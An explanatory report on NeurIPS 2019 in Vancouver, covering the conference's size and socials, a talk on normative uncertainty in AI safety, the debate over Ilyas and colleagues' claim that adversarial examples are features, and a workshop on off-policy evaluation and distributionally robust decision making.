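# NeurIPS 2019 in Vancouver: robustness, safe decision-making and the last in-person meeting before the pandemic

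## The conference, its programme and its social events

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is an annual research meeting on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers present papers there that have passed peer review. In *Join PAI at NeurIPS 2019* (2019), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies and civil-society groups, called it the largest international AI gathering in the world. The 33rd edition took place in Vancouver, Canada, from 8 to 14 December 2019 and was the last held in person before the COVID-19 pandemic.

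Several events during the week covered safe and reliable AI. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues presented a much-debated paper on why tiny changes to an image fool image-recognition programs. A Friday workshop covered safety and robustness in decision making, and a Saturday workshop covered machine learning with mathematical guarantees. There was also an evening social event for people concerned with the longer-term behaviour of AI.

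### Size and programme

Reports of the attendance differ by thousands. Hauert (2019), in *Live Coverage of #NeurIPS2019*, wrote of more than 10,000 people as the week began, while AIhub's *Watch the invited talks (and much more) from #NeurIPS2019* (2019) put the number at 16,000 near its end. The official figure is 13,000, which NeurIPS (2020) gave in a fact sheet and NeurIPS (2025) repeated. It matches the registrations that Synced's *NeurIPS 2019 the numbers* (2019) reported during the conference. By the official count, attendance had grown by half in one year, from 8,648 in Montreal, and fivefold since 2014. AIhub's *NeurIPS continues to grow in size and diversity initiatives* (2019) reported that the organisers introduced a ticket lottery and that a long waitlist remained after more than 13,000 people had received tickets.

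The number of papers had also grown. *What we learned from NeurIPS 2019 data* (NeurIPS, 2019) reports 6,743 submissions, of which 6,614 were still under consideration when decisions went out. More than 4,500 reviewers wrote over 20,000 reviews, and the programme chairs accepted 1,428 papers, or 21.6 per cent of the 6,614. AIhub wrongly printed a rate of 15.5 per cent, though its own counts of 1,400 acceptances and 6,614 submissions give about 21 per cent.

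The NeurIPS (2019) programme book lists an industry exposition on Sunday and nine two-hour tutorials on Monday, including an overview of reinforcement learning and a session on fairness. Researchers presented accepted papers from Tuesday to Thursday, alongside invited talks on subjects as varied as single-cell biology and the design of interactive software. Synced counted 36 papers with full talks and 164 with five-minute "spotlights"; the other 1,228 appeared only as posters, with an author standing beside each to explain it.

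The organisers grouped the posters by topic that year, so the programme book shows roughly how they classified safety-related work. Thirty-three posters came under "adversarial learning" and 31 under "fairness, accountability and transparency". There was no heading for safety or alignment.

The conference devoted Friday and Saturday to 51 workshops and a competition track. A NeurIPS workshop is a day-long meeting on one topic, with its own organisers and call for papers. It is less formal than the main conference, and researchers often use it to present unfinished work.

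### Some terms

A *classifier* is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as labelling a photograph "dog" or "cat". It learns from *training data*, which are examples labelled with the correct category, by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Its developers then measure its accuracy on *test data*, which are labelled examples not used in training. Training and test examples usually come from the same source, so a high test score is good evidence that the classifier will be accurate on similar inputs, but weak evidence that it will be accurate on different ones.

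An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Suppose a classifier *f* correctly labels an image *x* as *y*. An attacker looks for a change *δ*, no larger than a small limit *ε*, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*. *Robustness* is, more broadly, how well a system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings are disturbed, or differ from those its developers used to build it. The cause may be an attacker, fog on a camera lens or a new group of patients at a hospital.

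In *reinforcement learning*, a system takes an action, its situation changes, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called a *policy*. A policy for treating diabetes, for instance, would map a patient's readings to a dose. Mistakes have longer-lasting effects than in classification, because a bad dose today changes the condition the system must treat tomorrow.

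A *guarantee*, in this literature, is a mathematical proof that some quantity stays within a stated limit under stated assumptions. A typical guarantee is that, with probability at least 95 per cent, a classifier will err on no more than a tenth of new inputs from the same source as its training data. It does not apply if the new inputs come from a different source.

*Alignment* means making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems far more capable than those of 2019. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay published ten months before the conference, described the goal as advanced systems that "reliably do things that people want them to do". It defined human values, roughly, as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. Robustness alone does not ensure alignment. A recommendation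 system rewarded only for clicks may keep maximising them through every disturbance, even if its users want it to stop.

### The first official socials

Companies had for some years thrown parties around NeurIPS, where people talked about research and jobs. The social chairs, Maria Skoularidou and Gergely Neu, complained in NeurIPS's *Call for social events* (2019) that these events "often failed to be inclusive". Companies did not explain their choice of guests, which favoured people from prestigious institutions or with good connections already. The conference's growth made this worse, because a newcomer among thousands of strangers was unlikely to meet someone with the same interests. So in 2019 the conference opened its own evening events to every registered participant.

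Any registered attendee could submit a one-page proposal for a social by 8 November. Each proposal needed at least two organisers, preferably from different institutions, and at least six guests who planned to come. A small committee under the social chairs selected the socials and promised answers a week after the deadline. It looked for topics that might draw 100 to 150 people, the most the rooms would take, and for formats other than research talks, such as debates and round tables. Non-technical subjects were welcome. The conference provided a room but no money, so organisers who wanted food or sound equipment had to find a sponsor.

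The committee chose 15 socials. Reinforcement learning, learning theory, well-being, disability, and machine learning for space science each had an evening. The Partnership on AI ran a social for people trying to promote ethical practices inside their companies. The organisers were evidently pleased with the first year's socials, because they kept the format. NeurIPS (2022) counted 15 socials in 2021 and 16 in 2022.

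The conference's official "Meetups", also new in 2019, were separate from the socials and took place outside Vancouver. There were 79 Meetups, 28 of them in Africa, across 35 countries. They were partly a response to the shortage of places and to the visa refusals that kept many researchers from attending. Larochelle (2020), a programme chair in 2019 and general chair the year after, explained that Meetups were open to anyone in the wider machine-learning community, without registration. KAUST Machine Learning Hub (2019), at a university in Saudi Arabia, hosted a typical one, which streamed three of the main lectures live and added a programming tutorial and a student workshop.

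### Human Aligned AI, and gatherings off the programme

The social most closely related to AI alignment was "Human Aligned AI", held on Thursday 12 December from 7 to 10 pm in rooms 205 to 207 of the convention centre's west building. Claudia Shi was the contact. According to the programme book, it would include informal presentations on how machine-learning researchers could address pressing world problems, and open discussion of which problems and timescales deserved their attention, including the choice of "influencing long-term trajectory of AI vs ML for immediate social impact". People who wanted to work on projects with high social impact could also meet one another there.

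The entry invites a broader range of work than its title suggests. Apart from the title, it contains nothing about systems that pursue the wrong goals or how to train them to do otherwise. A researcher working on crop yields or medical diagnosis would have fitted in as well as one worried about machines more capable than people. The framing touches on a real disagreement over whether to prioritise long-term or immediate work. Those who favour long-term work argue that decisions about very capable AI could affect everyone for a long time, and that the technical problems may take years to solve. Supporters of immediate work argue that it benefits people who exist now, and that a researcher can find out within months whether a project helped.

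The entry describes what was planned, and there seems to be no public account from an organiser or guest that gives the speakers' names, the size of the audience or the course of the discussion. The figure of 100 to 150 people in the call for socials was a target for proposals, not a headcount. Four other socials ran at the same hour, including a British-style parliamentary debate and an event on start-ups with an open bar.

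Unofficial gatherings are even less well documented. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, had by then drawn many people into AI safety. With 13,000 researchers in the city, some of these people presumably met over dinner that week, but no public record appears to establish the date, host or attendance of any such meeting.

The main programme included work by alignment researchers. In September, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that the conference had accepted a paper by Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah, Tom Griffiths, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and two co-authors from elsewhere (CHAI, 2019). *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* is about game-playing systems that learn through self-play, by playing with copies of themselves. Such a system comes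 to expect partners who behave as it does. This hardly matters against a human opponent, since a human who departs from the best play is easier to beat, but it is a handicap with a human teammate, because the system plans around moves that the human will not make. The paper's remedy is for the system to learn about humans.

### "Hard Choices in AI Safety"

None of the 51 workshop titles mentions alignment, and only one, that of the decision-making workshop, contains the word "safety". Several other workshops covered related concerns, including privacy, autonomous driving and fairness in healthcare. Individual talks could go beyond a workshop's title, as did "Hard Choices in AI Safety", which was scheduled from 11:30 to 11:35 am at the Saturday workshop AI for Social Good. The speakers were Roel Dobbe of the AI Now Institute at New York University, Thomas Krendl Gilbert of Berkeley and Yonatan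 Mintz of Georgia Tech.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz started from normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do or value rather than about facts. Before engineers can make a surveillance or medical system safe, somebody has to decide which harms count, and to which people. The speakers held that this uncertainty is inherent in debates about AI safety, and they treated it as a problem of vagueness. "Safe" would then resemble "bald" or "heap", which have clear cases at both ends but no exact boundary that measurement could find. Developers still have to draw a line, and the speakers said such dilemmas arise in a system's design, training and deployment.

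The speakers described the dilemmas using the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and the two are not equal. For example, someone might be torn between a career in law and one in music. If the careers were equal in value, a slightly higher salary in law should decide the matter, yet the person may well remain torn. Chang calls such options "on a par". Further calculation does not produce an answer in these cases, and someone has to commit to one option. For AI, the speakers wanted affected people to take part in that commitment. They adopted the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that democratic institutions are good at gathering knowledge, and proposed building distinct forms of dissent into the development of a system.

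*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the November paper on which the talk rested, cites work on a rival way to handle the same uncertainty, which treats competing moral theories as voters, weights each by how plausible it seems, and computes a decision. This appeals to engineers because a machine could do it. It is a sensible hedge if there is a right answer that people don't know yet, but if the question has no determinate answer until a community gives it one, the programmer has already made a choice by setting the weights, though the calculation hides this.

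*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later version of the paper, firmly favours indeterminacy. It warns developers that technical methods for resolving indeterminate situations have limits, and asks for feedback channels at the major stages of development so that stakeholders can give meaning to possible specifications. It also observes that building a system creates new social situations, so developers cannot collect everyone's values only once, at the start.

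The account of the problem is more convincing than the proposed solution. Someone must still decide who counts as a stakeholder and when an objection is strong enough to stop a release, and those questions are as vague as "safe" was. A company with a deadline can also hear objections and release the product anyway. The argument was conceptual, with no experiment to test whether organised dissent makes systems safer, and its examples were the surveillance and healthcare systems of the day. It is still relevant to alignment in general, because "what people intend" is a usable target only to the extent that people have settled what they intend.

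### After Vancouver

The programme book listed the next two meetings as Vancouver again in 2020 and Sydney in 2021. An early NeurIPS web page gave the Vancouver dates as 6 to 12 December 2020. In June 2020 the organisers decided to hold that year's meeting online instead, according to their later notice, preserved in CPS-VO's *NeurIPS 2020* (2020). Without travel costs or a limit on seats, participation rose to 22,011 by the official count. Posters moved to a two-dimensional virtual space where attendees steered a figure between them. Larochelle hoped this would bring back some of the chance encounters of a hallway.

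Sydney also lost its turn as host of the 2021 meeting. Ranzato and Sejnowski (2021) confirmed in *Highlights and Updates on Virtual NeurIPS 2021* that the conference would be fully online for a second year, citing the health of attendees. *Worlds largest machine learning conference comes to Australia*, from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had included a forecast that the meeting would bring trade, investment and talent.

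In-person meetings resumed in New Orleans on 28 November 2022, followed by a separate online week. Fewer than 10,000 people attended in person. The conference first passed its Vancouver attendance in 2023, when NeurIPS (2023) reported 13,307 in-person registrations, again in New Orleans. Sydney is scheduled to host the meeting from 6 to 12 December 2026, five years later than planned, with satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026).

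## Ilyas and colleagues on why adversarial examples exist

By 2019, researchers had known for several years that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Most explanations attributed this to a flaw in the model or to limited data. One was that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so thousands of tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. Another was overfitting, in which a model fits incidental details of its training images and draws the boundary between two classes too close to real examples. Other researchers pointed to a shortage of training data, or to the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, where most points can lie near some boundary.

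Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Developers train a classifier only to get labels right, so it uses any pattern that helps, whether or not a person can see it. Some of these patterns predict the label well on new images, yet a small perturbation reverses them. On this account, the attacker changes real evidence about the label and the classifier responds as it was trained to, so removing flaws such as overfitting would not be enough to make it robust.

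### Useful and robust features

In the paper, a *feature* is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and *f* is scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is *ρ-useful* if E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ* for some positive *ρ*, where E is the average over all images. It is *γ-robustly useful* if E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, where the minimum is over every perturbation *δ* the attacker may use. A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images, but the average of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) falls below zero under attack.

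For example, an input might consist of two numbers. Feature A equals the label 90 per cent of the time and its opposite otherwise, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Feature B is always 0.1 times the label. Once rescaled to unit variance, it matches the label exactly, so its usefulness is 1. If an attacker can shift each number by up to 0.2, A's usefulness drops to 0.6, so A is robust. B moves from 0.1 times the label to −0.1 times the label, or from 1 to −1 after rescaling, and points to the wrong class every time. Standard training still favours B because B is never wrong on the training inputs.

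*Adversarial training* trains the model on perturbed images. For each batch of images, the program looks for the perturbation that causes the greatest error. It uses projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps in the direction that raises the error fastest, without exceeding the size limit. The program then adjusts the model to label the perturbed images correctly. In the example, this would push the model towards A. The model would resist the attack, but its accuracy on unperturbed inputs would fall from 100 to 90 per cent.

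### The robustified and relabelled datasets

The features in real photographs are not labelled, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained models to separate the robust features from the rest. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and repeated the experiments on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

To make a "robustified" training set, Ilyas and colleagues began with an adversarially trained classifier. The last layer of such a network computes the label from a list of numbers, which they took to be the features the robust model uses. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same list as the first. They gave the result the first image's label. Because they had chosen the starting image at random, whatever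 remained of it should not have helped to predict that label.

A new classifier, trained on these images in the ordinary way, reached 85.4 per cent accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images. Its robust accuracy was 48.2 per cent against perturbations of size 0.25 and 21.9 per cent against size 0.5. (Size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.) A classifier trained normally on the original images scored 4.5 per cent and zero. When the researchers built the dataset from a normally trained model instead, robust accuracy was 0.8 per cent and zero, so the procedure alone does not explain the gain. Altering the data produced some robustness with no change in the training method, but much less than adversarial training, which scored 82.5 and 70.9 per cent on the same two tests.

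Ilyas and colleagues built the relabelled datasets to test whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a target class, perturbed the image by at most 0.5 so that a normally trained classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. For one dataset they chose the target at random. For the other they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". To a person, either dataset looks like the original with wrong labels. The researchers then trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

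| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed labels is the harder test, because the visible shapes mislead consistently. A classifier that had learned to call cat shapes "deer" would get every real cat wrong. Yet the team's classifier gave the correct label for 43.7 per cent of the test images and the shifted label for only 16.2 per cent. When the team made the perturbations with an adversarially trained model instead, the classifier gave the correct label for 5.8 per cent and the shifted label for 65.5 per cent. The perturbations from the normal model must therefore have contained information about their target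 classes that also holds for new photographs, and it is hard to see how accidents of one model could have produced such information.

### Transfer between models, and a case with exact answers

An adversarial example made to fool one model often fools others, including models with a different design. This is more likely if models trained on similar data pick up similar non-robust features than if each model has its own random flaws, because reversing a feature misleads every model that uses it. To test this explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label dataset, which they had made by attacking a sixth model, a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this dataset. The result fits the explanation, although five designs are a small sample.

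The paper also proves results for a simple classification problem. The data form two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points with opposite centres and the same spread, and the classifier predicts which cloud a point came from. It measures distance relative to the spread of the data, so a small change has a large effect in a direction where the clouds are narrow. The attacker's changes, however, are limited by ordinary distance. The mismatch between these two measures creates the vulnerability. For a given total spread, the vulnerability is lowest when the clouds are round. Adversarial training finds the same centres as standard training but learns a rounder spread than the true one, so the classifier relies less on the narrow directions. Whether a feature is "non-robust" therefore depends on a measure of similarity that people chose.

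### The exchange in *Distill*

The paper had been online since May 2019, so the argument about it was well under way before the conference. In August, the online journal *Distill* published comments by other researchers and replies from the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by building adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His method pushes one classifier towards the target class while keeping ten others, trained separately on the same task, at the correct label. These attacks fooled the first classifier 98.6 per cent of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with these images, the classifier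 trained on them was 2.5 per cent accurate on real photographs, so it had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise even when the data seem to contain no non-robust features. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. A classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust classifier, which suggests that overfitting was the cause.

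Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from features, so fixing bugs will not get rid of the problem. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between models and that classifiers trained on them do not generalize, as their account of transfer predicts. This is a good reply, though it defends a weaker claim than "not bugs" in the paper's title. Nakkiran also found that with the standard attack and a limit on the change to each pixel, his new classifier followed the shifted labels more often than the true ones, by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent. The preference for non-robust features in the original experiment therefore depends on how the perturbations are made.

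A second concern was that the relabelled images might still contain robust features. An attack that nudges an image towards "frog" might make it very slightly greener, and a model could learn from that faint but robust cue. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a simple classifier restricted to ten features he could prove were robust. Trained on the random-label dataset, it scored 23.5 per cent on real CIFAR-10 images. Goh compared this with a total of 88 per cent, which is the Restricted ImageNet result. The correct CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3 per cent, which makes leakage look more serious. On the fixed-label dataset his classifier scored 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing, and he concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy there. Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had designed the fixed-label version partly to rule out such leakage.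 The fixed-label result of 43.7 per cent is therefore better evidence for their claim than the random-label result of 63.3 per cent.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer thought the field was studying too narrow a problem. Models fail on many kinds of unfamiliar input because they rely on superficial patterns, and small worst-case perturbations are only one way to expose this. They cited models that had reached 50 per cent accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes using only fine detail, in images that look plain grey to a person. They also warned that adversarial training can make a model worse in other conditions. In one study it cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that models need to withstand far more than small pixel changes, and took the grey images as further evidence that models use patterns people can't see. They had no answer to the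 fog result, which is a reason to read "robust accuracy" as resistance to only one kind of attack.

### Later tests

Researchers have since repeated the central experiment in other settings. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the random relabelling to medical images, producing a dataset that would look to a radiologist like ordinary scans with the wrong diagnoses. It found that useful non-robust features are common there too.

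It is less clear whether such features belong to the data or to the way a model learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested such features on models that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches of an image or removing noise from it. They trained each model on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier using what the model had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy after training on normal images. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 0.791 of normal accuracy under every training method, while non-robust features kept as little as 0.307. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

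Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This does not refute the original claim, because Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature as one that predicts the label, and these features do. But it limits the explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two models trained on the same photographs may not share weaknesses if they learned in different ways.

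In January 2026, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues replicated the relabelling experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with 62.0 per cent accuracy for random labels and 33.4 per cent for fixed ones. Their results for the robustified data were weaker. At a limit of 3/255, meaning that each colour value may move by 3 of its 255 steps, a model trained on such data had 42.2 per cent robust accuracy, against 83.2 per cent for adversarial training. At 8/255 the figures were 2.0 and 61.6 per cent. The 8/255 test is harsher than the original one, because changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives a perturbation of about 1.7 on the scale where Ilyas and colleagues stopped at 0.5, but the adversarially trained model still classified most images correctly.

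Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at 8/255 on a model trained on the robustified data exploited non-robust features rather than bugs of Nakkiran's kind. The model had somehow learned these features again from images meant to exclude them. Their explanation is that a robust feature can be a combination of many non-robust ones, so a model trained normally on robustified images can still learn the non-robust parts. If that is right, no dataset can fully replace adversarial training, and the division into two kinds of feature is too simple.

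To tell bugs from features, the team attacked one model and observed four others trained from different random starting points. If the perturbed image also changed the others' output, they counted the attack as using features; if the others' output hardly changed, they counted it as a bug. Against a normally trained model, about half of the successful attacks at a strength of 1/255 were bugs by one of their thresholds. The share fell to 32 per cent at 3/255, 10 per cent at 5/255 and almost zero at 8/255, so weak attacks often exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly use features. Because the method uses transfer to identify features, these results are not evidence that features cause transfer. However, the attacks also differed in how well they survived random cropping, rotation and colour changes. After these changes, 86 per cent of images built to be non-transferable went back to their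 correct label, while 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong one.

### Superposition

Researchers have recently looked for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that partly overlap, which is called *superposition*. Normally few features are active at once, so the overlap does little harm. But an attacker can slightly activate many features together, so that their small effects on one target feature add up.

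Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could show only that adversarial training lowered an indirect measure of superposition, because nobody had a way to adjust it there directly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task where they knew the right answer for every possible input. All 1,000 attempted attacks failed when there were enough dimensions for every class to have its own direction. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded. They transferred between models 5 per cent of the time when the inputs were unrelated,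 so that each model arranged its features differently, and 98 per cent of the time when strong correlations forced all the models into the same arrangement.

Ilyas and colleagues treat brittleness as a property of a pattern in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern may be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on what it overlaps with. They present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability, and their strongest evidence comes from networks they deliberately made narrow.

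The two accounts may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, and with fewer features to represent, they had less superposition. The experiment shows how the two accounts could fit together, but its weak features were 30 times fainter than the strong ones, and the networks were reconstructing inputs rather than classifying them.

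### Robustness from unlabelled images

If adversarial training makes a model discard non-robust features, the model can learn less from each image and should need more images. Earlier theory also suggested that robust models need more data. In a simplified problem with *d* input dimensions, one labelled example can be enough to train a good ordinary classifier, while a robust one needs a number that grows with the square root of *d*. Because labels are expensive, Yair Carmon, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues asked in another paper at the conference, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, whether the extra examples need them. In theory they do not, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) also proves that unlabelled examples can close the gap, again using a number that grows with the square root of *d*.

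They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images, used it to guess labels for 500,000 unlabelled images from the internet, and applied adversarial training to all the images. Robust accuracy at 8/255 reached 62.5 per cent, more than five points above the previous best, and accuracy on unperturbed images was 89.7 per cent. The extra data also helped classifiers whose robustness is provable because they average over added noise. On a dataset of house numbers, the benefit from unlabelled images was within a point of the benefit from labelled ones.

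AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that became the standard test in 2020, lowered the 62.5 per cent to 59.5. Progress since then has been slow. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent on the same test, using much larger models and many artificially generated training images. They projected that accuracy would level off near 90 per cent with further scaling, and estimated that people would do no better, because some perturbations within the 8/255 limit change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

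## The workshop on safety and robustness in decision making

The workshop met on Friday 13 December in East Ballroom A. It was about systems that make decisions, such as how to dose a patient or steer a car, rather than classifiers. Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Facebook AI Research organised it with Shie Mannor of the Technion, Yisong Yue of Caltech, Marek Petrik of the University of New Hampshire and Yinlam Chow of Google Research. According to the workshop's web page, *Safety and Robustness in Decision Making* (NeurIPS, 2019), the organisers wanted systems that interact safely with their users and perform well despite noise, a changing environment, and wrong or uncertain models.

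NeurIPS's *Call for Papers* (2019) used "safe" in two ways. A policy could be safe relative to a baseline, meaning it reached a certain level of performance, or safe in that it avoided certain undesirable situations, such as a collision. The organisers also complained that "robustness" had acquired too many meanings, and that existing robust methods often gave up too much performance to guard against the worst case.

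### Evaluating a policy from old records

Nathan Kallus of Cornell University spoke about why off-policy evaluation becomes so difficult when many decisions follow one another. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do from data collected under another. For example, a hospital that can't experiment freely could use records of what its doctors did to estimate how well a dosing program would work before using it on patients.

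The basic method is importance sampling, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains. For each recorded step, the analyst divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's probability of taking it. The product of these ratios over a run is the run's weight. The estimate is the average, across runs, of each run's weight times its total reward. It is right on average as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

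Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one always picks the first. Each step then has a ratio of 2 if the recorded action was the first and 0 if it was the second. Over 20 steps, a run gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, if all 20 actions match the new policy, and zero otherwise. Only about one run in a million matches, so a hospital with 10,000 records has roughly a 1 per cent chance of holding even one. Without a matching run, it will estimate the new policy's value as zero. Researchers call this problem the *curse of horizon*, where the horizon is the number of steps.

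Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out the smallest error that any standard method could achieve under different assumptions about the process. If each new state can depend on everything that happened before, the mean squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of runs only if the weights grow more slowly than 1/*γ*ᵗ, where *t* is the step and *γ* is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. Above that threshold, some problems cannot be solved with any amount of data. In the example, the weights double at every step, so *γ* would have to be below one half. A reward ten steps away would then count for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, which is too heavy a discount for judging a medical treatment.

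The problem is easier for a *Markov* process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A patient in a given condition on day 15 then provides information about that condition, whatever doses came earlier. The analyst can compare how often the two policies reach each state instead of multiplying ratios over the whole history. If the rules of the process also stay the same over time, the analyst can pool the days as well as the patients, and the error shrinks as the total number of recorded steps grows. Even one long run can be enough, provided that the influence of the starting point gradually fades and that the states the new policy would reach occurred often enough under the old one.

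The method that Kallus presented, *Double Reinforcement Learning*, takes advantage of this. It learns two quantities from the records: the future reward to expect after each action in each state, and, for each state, the ratio of the new policy's visits to the old policy's. The predicted rewards give a first estimate. The program then compares each prediction with what happened next in the records, weights the difference by the ratio, and uses the average to correct the estimate. With enough data, the estimate is right if either learned quantity is right, and it has the smallest possible error if the program learns both, even slowly. Earlier "doubly robust" estimators could also tolerate one bad model, but they made no use of the rules staying the same over time, so they gained less from long runs.

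Double Reinforcement Learning cannot supply information that the records lack. Kallus wrote in his abstract that the curse depends on the problem, not the method. Medical records are a hard case because doctors respond to things they never write down and medical practice changes over the years. Both violate the assumptions that the better error rates depend on.

Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University proposed bringing in human experts where statistical methods are not enough. One of her group's approaches finds several policies whose outcomes the data cannot distinguish, and lets people choose among them. In another, experts review the sources of sensitivity in an estimate and confirm or dismiss them. A clinician might recognise that one influential patient was a special case, which no calculation on the same records would reveal.

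Language models have since made the curse of horizon a practical problem for AI developers. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a 200-token answer is a series of 200 decisions. If a new model gives each of those tokens a probability 5 per cent higher than the old model did, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. *OTROPE* (2026) describes such weights as unreliable for this reason, and notes that companies selling access to a model often don't reveal the probabilities. It instead combines human ratings of some answers with a larger set of unrated answers from the new model. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also avoids these weights, by learning a simulation of the environment from old records and running the new agent inside it. Its estimate depends on the simulation's accuracy, which may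 be poor in situations that the old agent never entered.

### Planning for worse odds than the data show

Daniel Kuhn of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, discussed a simpler setting, in which the data come from the right source but are too few. His talk presented *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017). A decision-maker wants the decision with the lowest expected cost, but knows the probabilities of the outcomes only from a sample. The obvious estimate of the expected cost is the average cost in the sample. For a fixed decision, the true expected cost is higher than this estimate about half the time, however large the sample. Picking the decision with the lowest estimate from many makes underestimation more likely, because some decisions look good by luck.

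*Distributionally robust optimization* means choosing the decision that does best under the worst probability distribution close to the observed data. In the version that Van Parys and colleagues studied, the predicted cost of a decision *x* is

*ĉ*(*x*) = max { E_P[cost(*x*, *ξ*)] : I(*P̂*, *P*) ≤ *r* }, where I(*P̂*, *P*) = Σ *P̂*(*i*) log(*P̂*(*i*)/*P*(*i*)).

Here *ξ* is the uncertain outcome, *P̂* contains the observed frequencies, and *P* is any distribution that might have produced them. *I* is the *relative entropy*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *i*. The radius *r* limits how far *P* can be from *P̂*. The decision-maker computes *ĉ* for each decision and chooses the one with the lowest value.

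For instance, suppose a machine failed in 10 per cent of its recorded runs and *r* is 0.05. The highest failure rate *p* that the formula allows satisfies 0.1 log(0.1/*p*) + 0.9 log(0.9/(1 − *p*)) = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.22, so the owner should plan for a failure rate of about 22 per cent. If a failure costs $100 and a backup that prevents the loss costs $15, the backup is not worth buying at the recorded rate, where the expected loss is $10, but it is worth buying at the robust rate, where the expected loss is about $22.

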